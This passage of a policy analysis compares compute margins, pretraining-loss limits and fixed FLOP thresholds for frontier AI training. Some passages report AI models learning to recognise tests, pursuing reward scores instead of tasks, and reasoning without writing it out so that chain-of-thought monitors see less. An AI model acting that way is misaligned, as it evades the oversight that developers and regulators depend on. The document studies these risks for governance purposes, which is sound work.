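Kaplan expects this to continue. He thinks a developer that places no limit on the speed of its own research might stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it to run experiments and generate synthetic data. Anthropic's spending fits this. You found that it has grown fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026. A promise about the size of single runs would not restrict the research that makes those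 runs so efficient.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A smaller run can also lead because developers have learned to get much more out of reinforcement learning. Kaplan shows this by comparing pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reproduces. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company.

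| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4o's, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than all three, yet it scored 12 points lower than o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's article, also notes this.

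This comparison is direct evidence about loss but only indirect evidence about compute, because a margin that counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning would include the compute used for the latter. Epoch AI has no figure for o3, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it took less compute in total than GPT-4.5. But the comparison shows that how a developer divides its compute between the two stages can matter more than a moderate difference in the total.

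### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki had proposed a different measure on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the abilities of modern AI come mostly from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, one simple process that is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. He therefore wants developers to compare pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. As a first step he published OpenAI's losses, although this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

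Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), explains the calculation. The model reads a text it has not seen before, and at each token one looks up the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The formula e^(−loss) converts a model's loss into the probability it typically assigns to the right token. A loss of 0.69, for example, corresponds to a probability of 50%. On OpenAI's test text, the typical probability was 40% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra (loss 0.761), and 48% for an unreleased OpenAI model from November (loss 0.732).

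Pachocki singles out losses between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability reaches one half. Judging from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" in that range (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests, and today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them.

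Pachocki gives no number for the first of his common limits, so it can't be assumed to be 0.68 or 0.70. He would base it on loss "and other measurements". Before crossing it, developers would have to reach a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that he leaves open who would decide that developers had reached a milestone.

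### How fast the loss is falling

There may not be much time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI had measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the faster pace continued from the unreleased November model, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

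Such an extrapolation depends on what caused the change. AI systems that speed up AI research may have caused it, but gw offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the rapid fall was OpenAI catching up, and the fall should slow down. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the losses of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account.

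According to figures listed by 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 0.043 a year until its unreleased November model. The rate roughly doubled rather than rising sevenfold, which is weak evidence that something particular happened at OpenAI. It is weak because the list skips from February 2025 to April 2026, so a sudden drop early in 2026 could be missing from it. 机器之心 itself describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026.

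The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Newer models train on more code, so they might do better on a test made of code without improving as much elsewhere. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and measured loss separately on code, web text and other material. The results agreed closely, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, though none of those models came from OpenAI's main series.

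### Objections to a limit on loss

Losses from different developers are not directly comparable, because a token may be a whole word for one model and half a word for another. A model that divides text into more tokens gets a lower loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 40. If one divides the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to it. Claude 1, a model from early 2023, had a reported loss of 0.313, so a limit of 0.70 applied to the published figures would have prohibited it.

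Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They seem to be right about the adjustment, since one can divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Ivanov corrected for tokens when he compared his 19 models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Until someone does, outsiders cannot tell from the published figures whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the lower loss.

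Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this immediately, but Kaplan lists subtler methods, such as adding a second training objective or formatting the training data differently from the test data, that could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. A developer would lose almost nothing by using them, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. By contrast, it could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

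Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors could read the training code and data, and train a suspect model a little further to reveal hidden abilities. They worry more about cases where nobody can tell whether a change is manipulation. For instance, a company might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would change the model's loss. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

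The most serious objection is that the limit would not restrict reinforcement learning. Ivanov fitted a line to predict an open-weight model's capability score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35 to 75%) did not depend on lower loss, and a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace. The effect could be smaller still, because developers would have an incentive to put more effort into methods the limit does not cover. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

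Kaplan argues that such a shift would also be dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Better pretraining seems to help. 机器之心 reports that among four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together, those with stronger pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its low score may partly reflect better behaviour during tests.

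Kaplan acknowledges an opposite danger. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. He still thinks that restricting only pretraining is riskier. The same concern applies to a compute margin that counts only pretraining, because it would reward a developer for moving compute into reinforcement learning.

A limit on finished models also lets unused research accumulate. A company that may not train a better model can still find better methods, and capability could jump if the limit ends or someone steals those methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, considers this a fundamental flaw and would rather restrict research compute. Larsen and colleagues agree about the danger but still favour Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because a temporary delay gives everyone time and developers could amend an imperfect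 standard once they had one. They would favour it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Under a compute margin, unused research would accumulate in this way only if compute were limiting the developer, which may not have been true of Anthropic in 2026.

### Margins in loss or capability

Instead of adopting common limits, a developer could use loss or capability for a relative margin. On a capability index the rule would be

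own score ≤ S − d

where S is the best score of any other developer's model and d is the margin in points. This would remove the weakness that Anthropic's disclosure exposed. A developer with unusually good methods could not have the most capable model while keeping its promise, however little compute it used.

The target would still move. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The table shows how this affects the lag and includes the changes of pace in loss and compute for comparison. The capability figures use the recent trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov quotes from Epoch AI.

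| Margin | Lag at the slower pace | Lag at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, k = 5 | 17 months (3.2-fold a year) | 12 months (fivefold a year) |
| Capability, 10 points | 14 months (8.7 points a year) | 7 months (16.6 points a year) |
| OpenAI's loss, 0.03 | 16 months (0.022 a year) | 2 months (0.156 a year) |

A margin in loss would have been the least predictable of the three. The compute margin looks steadiest only because the table leaves out the plateau, when the lag has no definite length.

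The pace also differs between companies. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the overall speed-up was two separate ones. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not until late 2025. A developer that had defined its margin by one named rival could therefore have seen its lag halve while the rest of the field kept its earlier pace.

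In some ways capability is easier to check than compute. Anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, but developers usually keep the size of a run secret, and those other than OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep the loss secret too. Measurement error also matters less for capability. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about five months of progress. A compute estimate that is correct to within a factor of three is uncertain by eight months in each direction.

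A model's score depends on how the tester sets it up. In Kaplan's comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The 3-point difference might shrink or disappear in an equal test. A follower would have an incentive to test its own model in a weak configuration.

Unreleased models cause the same problem as undisclosed runs. Anthropic's November internal model scores 186.3, according to 机器之心. Suppose another developer had promised to stay 10 points below the best model. Its limit would be 169.4 if measured from Fable 5.2, slightly below the 169.9 of Fable 5, which came out in June. If measured from the internal model, the limit would rise to 176.3, almost exactly the score of GPT-6.2 Astra. By publishing the internal model's score, Anthropic would have allowed this developer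 about five more months of progress.

A developer can also calculate a run's compute before starting it, but learns the model's capability score only afterward. Loss is known a little earlier, at the end of pretraining, and can help forecast how strong the model will be. If the finished model scored above the limit, the developer would already have it and could only promise not to release or use it. A capability margin would therefore have to restrict use, including the developer's own use in research, which outsiders can hardly observe. Kaplan, who does not propose a margin, wants developers to keep loss as an early warning and to track finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies to test unreleased models.

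Pachocki's version refers to no other developer, so it avoids the moving target whatever unit it uses. The line stays in place until monitoring improves, however far ahead a rival gets, although by Ivanov's estimate models just behind the line would still gain about 7 points a year. The line also restrains different companies than a relative margin would. The leader would be the first to stop, while a developer well behind the frontier could advance as fast as it liked until it reached the line.

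## Fixed thresholds and how they age

Lawmakers have set fixed thresholds for training compute since 2023. A developer can check a planned run against such a threshold without knowing how large other developers' runs are. But the same number of operations produces more capability every year, and more companies can afford it.

### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid training

Under existing laws, a developer whose training run crosses a threshold has duties such as testing the model, reporting to a regulator or publishing its safety procedures. So far, only proposals would forbid training above a threshold. The table covers the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, a revoked American order, a framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, and a draft treaty. The last column compares each threshold with Grok 4's run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known.

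| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 | Grok 4 relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties | In force since August 2025 | 50 times |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Duty to report | Revoked in January 2025 | 5 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties | In force since January 2026 | 5 times |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Duties, if the developer is also large | Proposal | 50 times |
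| Draft treaty on superintelligence | 10^24 | Training prohibited | Proposal | 500 times |

The US and EU thresholds started at very different distances from the largest known training run. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the compute of GPT-4, then the largest known run. That December, EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train Gemini Ultra, which Google announced the same month. President Trump revoked the executive order four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, so as far as outsiders can tell, the order never applied to a released model.

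The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 also set a threshold at 10^26, but for a different purpose. According to Kumar and Manning, it put controls on models above that threshold to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. According to National Law Review, the law defines anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer", who must publish a transparency report when releasing such a model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee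 noted that the bill sets no specific standard for any of this. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A law with a fixed threshold can be of little use when something goes wrong, even if the company is far above the threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, thinks this was a mistake.

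Governments are moving towards prohibitions that are not based on compute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations that would let the state set baseline safety standards, order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement. The Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. These federal interventions concerned particular models, and a company could not have predicted them from the number of operations used in training.

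Anthropic's framework is mainly for the US federal government and would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report every six months. The financial tests probably determine who is covered more than the compute threshold does, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

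The draft treaty is much stricter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used for GPT-3 and a twentieth of that used for GPT-4. Relative to Grok 4, this limit is a k of 500, or almost four years behind a record that grows fivefold a year. No company has volunteered for anything like it, and MIRI would not expect one to, since it wants the United States and China to impose the limit on everybody.

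### How many models cross a fixed line

A fixed threshold that applies to two companies when a legislature adopts it may apply to dozens a few years later. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each fixed threshold by the end of 2028, and compared those counts with the number that would exceed a threshold that moves with the largest training run.

Their data came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had about 450 entries with a compute estimate. A model qualifies as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a new state of the art or has indisputable historical significance. They fitted the forecast to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the database lags by a few months.

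The method starts with the total compute the world will use for AI and divides it among individual models. An earlier analysis estimated that this total was growing 3.4-fold a year, whereas training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the slower figure three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and arrived at annual growth of about 4.1-fold. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

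Kumar and Manning used a pattern in the data to divide the training compute among models. They grouped models into size classes, each a factor of ten wide, and found that each class had used roughly ten times as much compute in total as the class below. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for 90% of all training compute and the next class for 8.6%. The result also depends on the size of the biggest run, because the size classes start from it. The biggest run had usually taken between 10 and 50% of a year's training compute (GPT-3 took 46% in 2020). Kumar and Manning let this share vary from 5 to 50% and favoured lower values for the future, since they expected more companies to train at the largest scale. Their program then drew random models until each class had used up its compute, and repeated this 1,000 times.

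The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25, total by year end | Above 10^26, total by year end | Within a factor of 10 of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

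The first two columns of forecasts are running totals and the last counts a single year, so the 165 models can't be compared directly with the 15. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly comparable figures. In 2026, about 17 new models would cross 10^26 FLOP, hardly more than the 15 near the record. In 2028, 34 would cross 10^26 and 48 would cross 10^25, compared with 15 near the record. The moving line therefore keeps a regulator's workload steady while a fixed line adds to it every year, but by 2028 the difference is closer to threefold than tenfold. The workload also depends on how far below the largest run the moving line is set. The median is 6 to 8 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, and 20 to 24 within one and a half orders.

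Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but it seems weaker than that because they had fitted the method to the same years and the intervals are wide. For 2021, the median prediction was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, with an interval of 5 to 34, and the database had 19. The result for 2024 is better evidence because they had not fitted the method to that year. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model.

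The database also omits models that never became notable, so the medians are more like lower bounds. The 90% intervals do not account for this bias, though Kumar and Manning suggest that planning for the whole interval gives some protection. The bias is small near the record, since almost any model of that size costs enough to qualify as notable. It could be large for a threshold far below the record, as the EU's may well be by 2028.

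A threshold that moves with the record may not capture as steady a number of models each year as the table suggests. Epoch AI projects that the number of models near the record will rise from three a year to 11 by 2030. That differs from the table's forecast in both level and trend, although both forecasts use Epoch AI's data. The plateau in the record could also change the count, because rivals can catch up and train more models just below it.

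The number of models above a threshold can differ from the number of companies a law covers. An EU rule does not apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, and it may apply to a company that modifies someone else's model, which the forecast does not count. Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast's median of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP for 2026. The true number might be lower, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its models were trained with 10^26 FLOP or less.

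### A line for regulators and a limit for developers

Kumar and Manning's moving line uses the same quantity as a restraint margin, M divided by some factor, but for nearly the opposite purpose. A regulator uses it to impose duties on developers above it, whereas a developer that promises a margin commits not to exceed it.

A regulator can therefore tolerate a factor-of-two error in M, the estimated size of the largest known run, much more easily than someone judging a developer's promise can. An estimate that is too low makes a few extra companies file reports with the regulator, but a developer that relies on one that is too high trains a larger model than it promised, and paperwork can't undo that.

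A regulatory threshold set relative to the largest run could also interact badly with a developer's promise to stay below that run. Suppose a government regulated every model within a factor of 10 of the largest run. A developer that stayed a factor of 5 below it would be covered, but one that stayed slightly more than a factor of 10 below would have no duties under the rule. This rewards restraint, and some developers might welcome it. But the most restrained developer would no longer have to report its runs, so outsiders would lose the evidence that it was keeping its promise. A regulator could avoid this by still requiring compute figures from any developer that asks for credit for holding back.

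Kumar and Manning specify how often the line is updated, which a promise must also do. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest model at the start of a three-month period and applies the resulting line to all training in that period, so developers know the limit for the whole quarter. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the line is out of date by a factor of about 1.5 by the end of each quarter. That is tolerable for a reporting duty and probably for a margin of 5 or more.

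### Three years under each rule

A margin and a fixed line are easier to compare as limits on one developer if they start at the same cap. Suppose the record is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer chooses between a margin of 5 and a fixed line of 10^26 FLOP. Both allow a run of 10^26 FLOP on the first day. The table shows each cap in later years if the record grows fivefold a year, if it stalls, and if better evidence during the first year lowers the estimate of the record to 3 × 10^26 FLOP and nobody exceeds that figure.

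| Rule and case | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line, all cases | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Margin of 5, record grows | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Margin of 5, record stalls | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Margin of 5, record revised down | 1.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

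If the record grows, the rules diverge quickly. By the third year, the margin allows a run 125 times as large as the fixed line does. The developer with the fixed line is by then limited to 1/625 of the record, a lag of four years. That lag grows by a year each year, while the developer with the margin stays one year behind.

Fivefold annual growth may not continue for three more years, because it would bring the record to 6.25 × 10^28 FLOP, more than ten times what all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done in 90 days. But even if the record grew only 3.2-fold a year, the margin would allow 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP after three years, 33 times the fixed line.

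While the record stalls, as it roughly has since July 2025, the margin and the fixed line are identical rules. They still carry different risks, because one announcement by a rival can suddenly multiply the limit under the margin, while nothing a rival does can change the fixed line.

The margin is stricter than a fixed threshold only after a downward revision. The revision cuts the cap by 40% even though nothing in the world has changed, and a developer that had already reserved chips for a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to shrink it. Once growth resumes at fivefold a year, the cap would recover in less than four months. A developer that wants the stricter limit in every case can promise to observe both limits.

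### Why a fixed line gets weaker

The table compares numbers of operations, and better methods let a developer get more capability out of each one. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. A run of size C, t years from now, would then be worth as much as a run of this size today:

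equivalent compute = C × 6^t

At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP next year would match one of 6 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is above the present record. After three years the factor is 216, so the fixed line in the table would permit a model that would take 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods, over 40 times the compute of Grok 4's run. Under the margin with a growing record, the figure would be 2.7 × 10^30 FLOP, because the developer would benefit from growth in both compute and efficiency.

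A fixed threshold therefore slows a developer without stopping it. A developer held at 10^26 FLOP still advances by a factor of 6 a year, while an unrestricted leader advances by a factor of 30. On a logarithmic scale, that is slightly more than half the leader's pace. Kaplan thinks the restricted developer might not fall behind at all.

Keeping the permitted capability constant would require lowering the threshold sixfold a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would become 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. If 10^26 was the right threshold in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, the equivalent in June 2026 was about 10^24. Anthropic's proposed 10^25 would then be ten times too high, and California's 10^26 a hundred times. If the rate were threefold a year, the equivalent would be around 6 × 10^24, much closer to Anthropic's figure. Nobody knows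 whether 10^26 was right in 2023, and no model of that size existed to test.

Fixed lines may not all weaken at the same rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4 times at 10^25. If many innovations are like this, part of the measured improvement came from developers moving to larger runs, where the new methods work better. A developer that has to stay at one size would not get that part of the improvement, so a fixed line would weaken more slowly than the sixfold rate implies. The effect should be strongest for the lowest lines, which would make the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 somewhat more durable than California's line.

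That matters because a prohibition has to hold for a long time. In December 2026, backslashN started a thread about what Anthropic's disclosure means for Plan A, a proposed international agreement. Plan A assumes that governments can safely let developers publish better algorithms, because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to use them. backslashN worried that if a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP or less, unwatched chips may already be enough, or will be soon. 2001zhaozhao replied with a narrower conclusion, that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes and the pause therefore has to be shorter.

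Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that even with the methods developers found in 2026, training a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's ceiling. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they would close that gap in a little over two and a half years. At threefold a year, they would take just over four. Both periods assume that research continues as it does now, but the treaty would also restrict research. Without those restrictions, its ceiling would need lowering well before most treaties come up for their first revision.

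### The arguments for each rule

Heim and Koessler, whom Kumar and Manning cite, describe a fixed legal threshold as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination, useful because compute correlates with capability and is easy to quantify. Supporters do not claim that the threshold marks where danger begins. California's approach depends on this modest aim. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that legislators who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, which it still does if its threshold is somewhat misplaced.

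Supporters of a fixed prohibition claim that models above a certain capability are too dangerous for anyone to build with present knowledge. If they are right, a rival's having already built something larger makes no difference, and a limit that rises because of the rival's run is perverse. The same reasoning leads them to want a treaty, because a company that stopped alone at 10^24 FLOP would give up its business and prevent very little.

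The case for a moving line in regulation is mostly practical. It keeps the number of covered models steady, which lets an agency plan its staff, as Kumar and Manning point out, and it spares companies that have fallen far behind the frontier. A developer's own promise needs a moving limit to serve the aims Amodei described in 2022, because those aims refer to what other companies build. A developer that adopted a fixed line alone would eventually fall too far behind to be useful, although better methods would narrow the gap. In 2026, a line of 10^26 would have held Anthropic back surprisingly little.

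Kumar and Manning think the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. Anthropic's four risk categories include both kinds of risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is about equally dangerous whether or not a stronger model exists. Relative strength matters more in offensive cyber operations, since defenders with a better model may find and repair the weaknesses first. Pressure on rivals to scale up, which a restraint margin is supposed to reduce, depends almost entirely on relative position. A margin is therefore a reasonable way to address racing but a poor way to address biological weapons, and a developer that gives both as reasons for its promise will probably need more than one limit.

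### How legal lines are updated

A fixed threshold weakens over time, so someone needs the power to update it. California considered three arrangements in little more than a year. *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new board. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. By September, the legislature had kept that power for itself and given the Department of Technology only an advisory role.

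Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code calls for recommendations from the department every January, with no end date. Even if the legislature responded to the first report by passing a bill in autumn 2027, the law would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after that report is due. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the new threshold would be six times weaker on its first day than when the department proposed it.

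It is also unclear whether the department should raise or lower the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats the review as a safeguard against "scope creep", because cheaper computing will take more developers over 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. But the computing needed to build dangerous models is falling, which is a reason to lower it, and Anthropic gives this as grounds for perhaps adding a capability threshold later. The law, as quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, says the definition should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". It pursues this relative aim with a fixed number. A developer that reached the frontier with runs of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the definition, and raising the threshold would make such exclusions more likely.

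Three of the criteria for the review would also be good tests of a voluntary promise. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A fixed threshold does better than a margin on all three. The developer needs to know only its own planned compute, and an outsider needs one estimate instead of two. But one estimate can still be badly wrong, as Nesov's original guess for Opus 4 may have been.

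Other proposals let officials update the threshold. The EU can raise or lower its threshold without rewriting the AI Act, as Kumar and Manning note, and the American framework of January 2025 gave the Commerce Department similar authority. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but a sixfold change could still occur between yearly reviews.

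A threshold tied to the largest training run would not need this kind of amendment, since it would move whenever a larger run took place. But someone would have to report how much compute that run used, and Anthropic's framework would make this harder by forbidding independent evaluators to disclose a model's size, which it classes as confidential along with architecture and cost. Evaluators could still tell the public whether a model had crossed 10^25 FLOP, but a rival that needed the actual figure to calculate its own cap would have to get it from the developer.

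## Writing the commitment and judging whether it was kept

No large developer has published a compute margin, so a drafter has no text to copy. The drafter has to decide what to count, what evidence establishes a record, which run is the reference, how large the margin is, on what date it applies, who checks, and what happens after a revision or a breach. An outside judge will later face the same questions. If the commitment leaves any of them open, the developer will be tempted to answer them in its own favour.

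### What to count

The safest starting point is to count every operation that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning and the generation of training data, and then list the exceptions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also lean toward inclusion on the related problem of defining the uses of compute that make AI more capable. They would much rather count an activity that turns out not to speed up AI than miss one that does, and they ignore activities that use very little compute. They also want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way.

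Small experiments are worth exempting. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. They had only a few cases, including the BLOOM project, where smaller models took about 63% of the compute. Public estimates of the record cover only final runs, so a developer that counted all its development work under a margin of 5 would typically keep its final run to about one-eleventh of the record. It is simpler to leave experiments out and apply the cap to each model separately, including models the developer abandons.

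The commitment should count total compute per model, because a developer could otherwise split a large run into several jobs that each look small. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and think cloud providers could probably detect it.

### What establishes a record

A rival's own statement is weak evidence, as xAI's three accounts of Grok 3 showed. A published estimate from a named independent body is better, provided the body publishes its evidence and a range of uncertainty. A reasonable standard, which Epoch AI uses for its "Confident" label, is a 90% range that extends no more than a factor of three either way. Estimates inferred from test scores would usually fail, since their errors can reach a factor of five. The estimate for Grok 3 would probably pass, but the one for Grok 4 might not, because it depends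 on an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. If it didn't, Grok 3 would be the reference, and the cap would hardly change.

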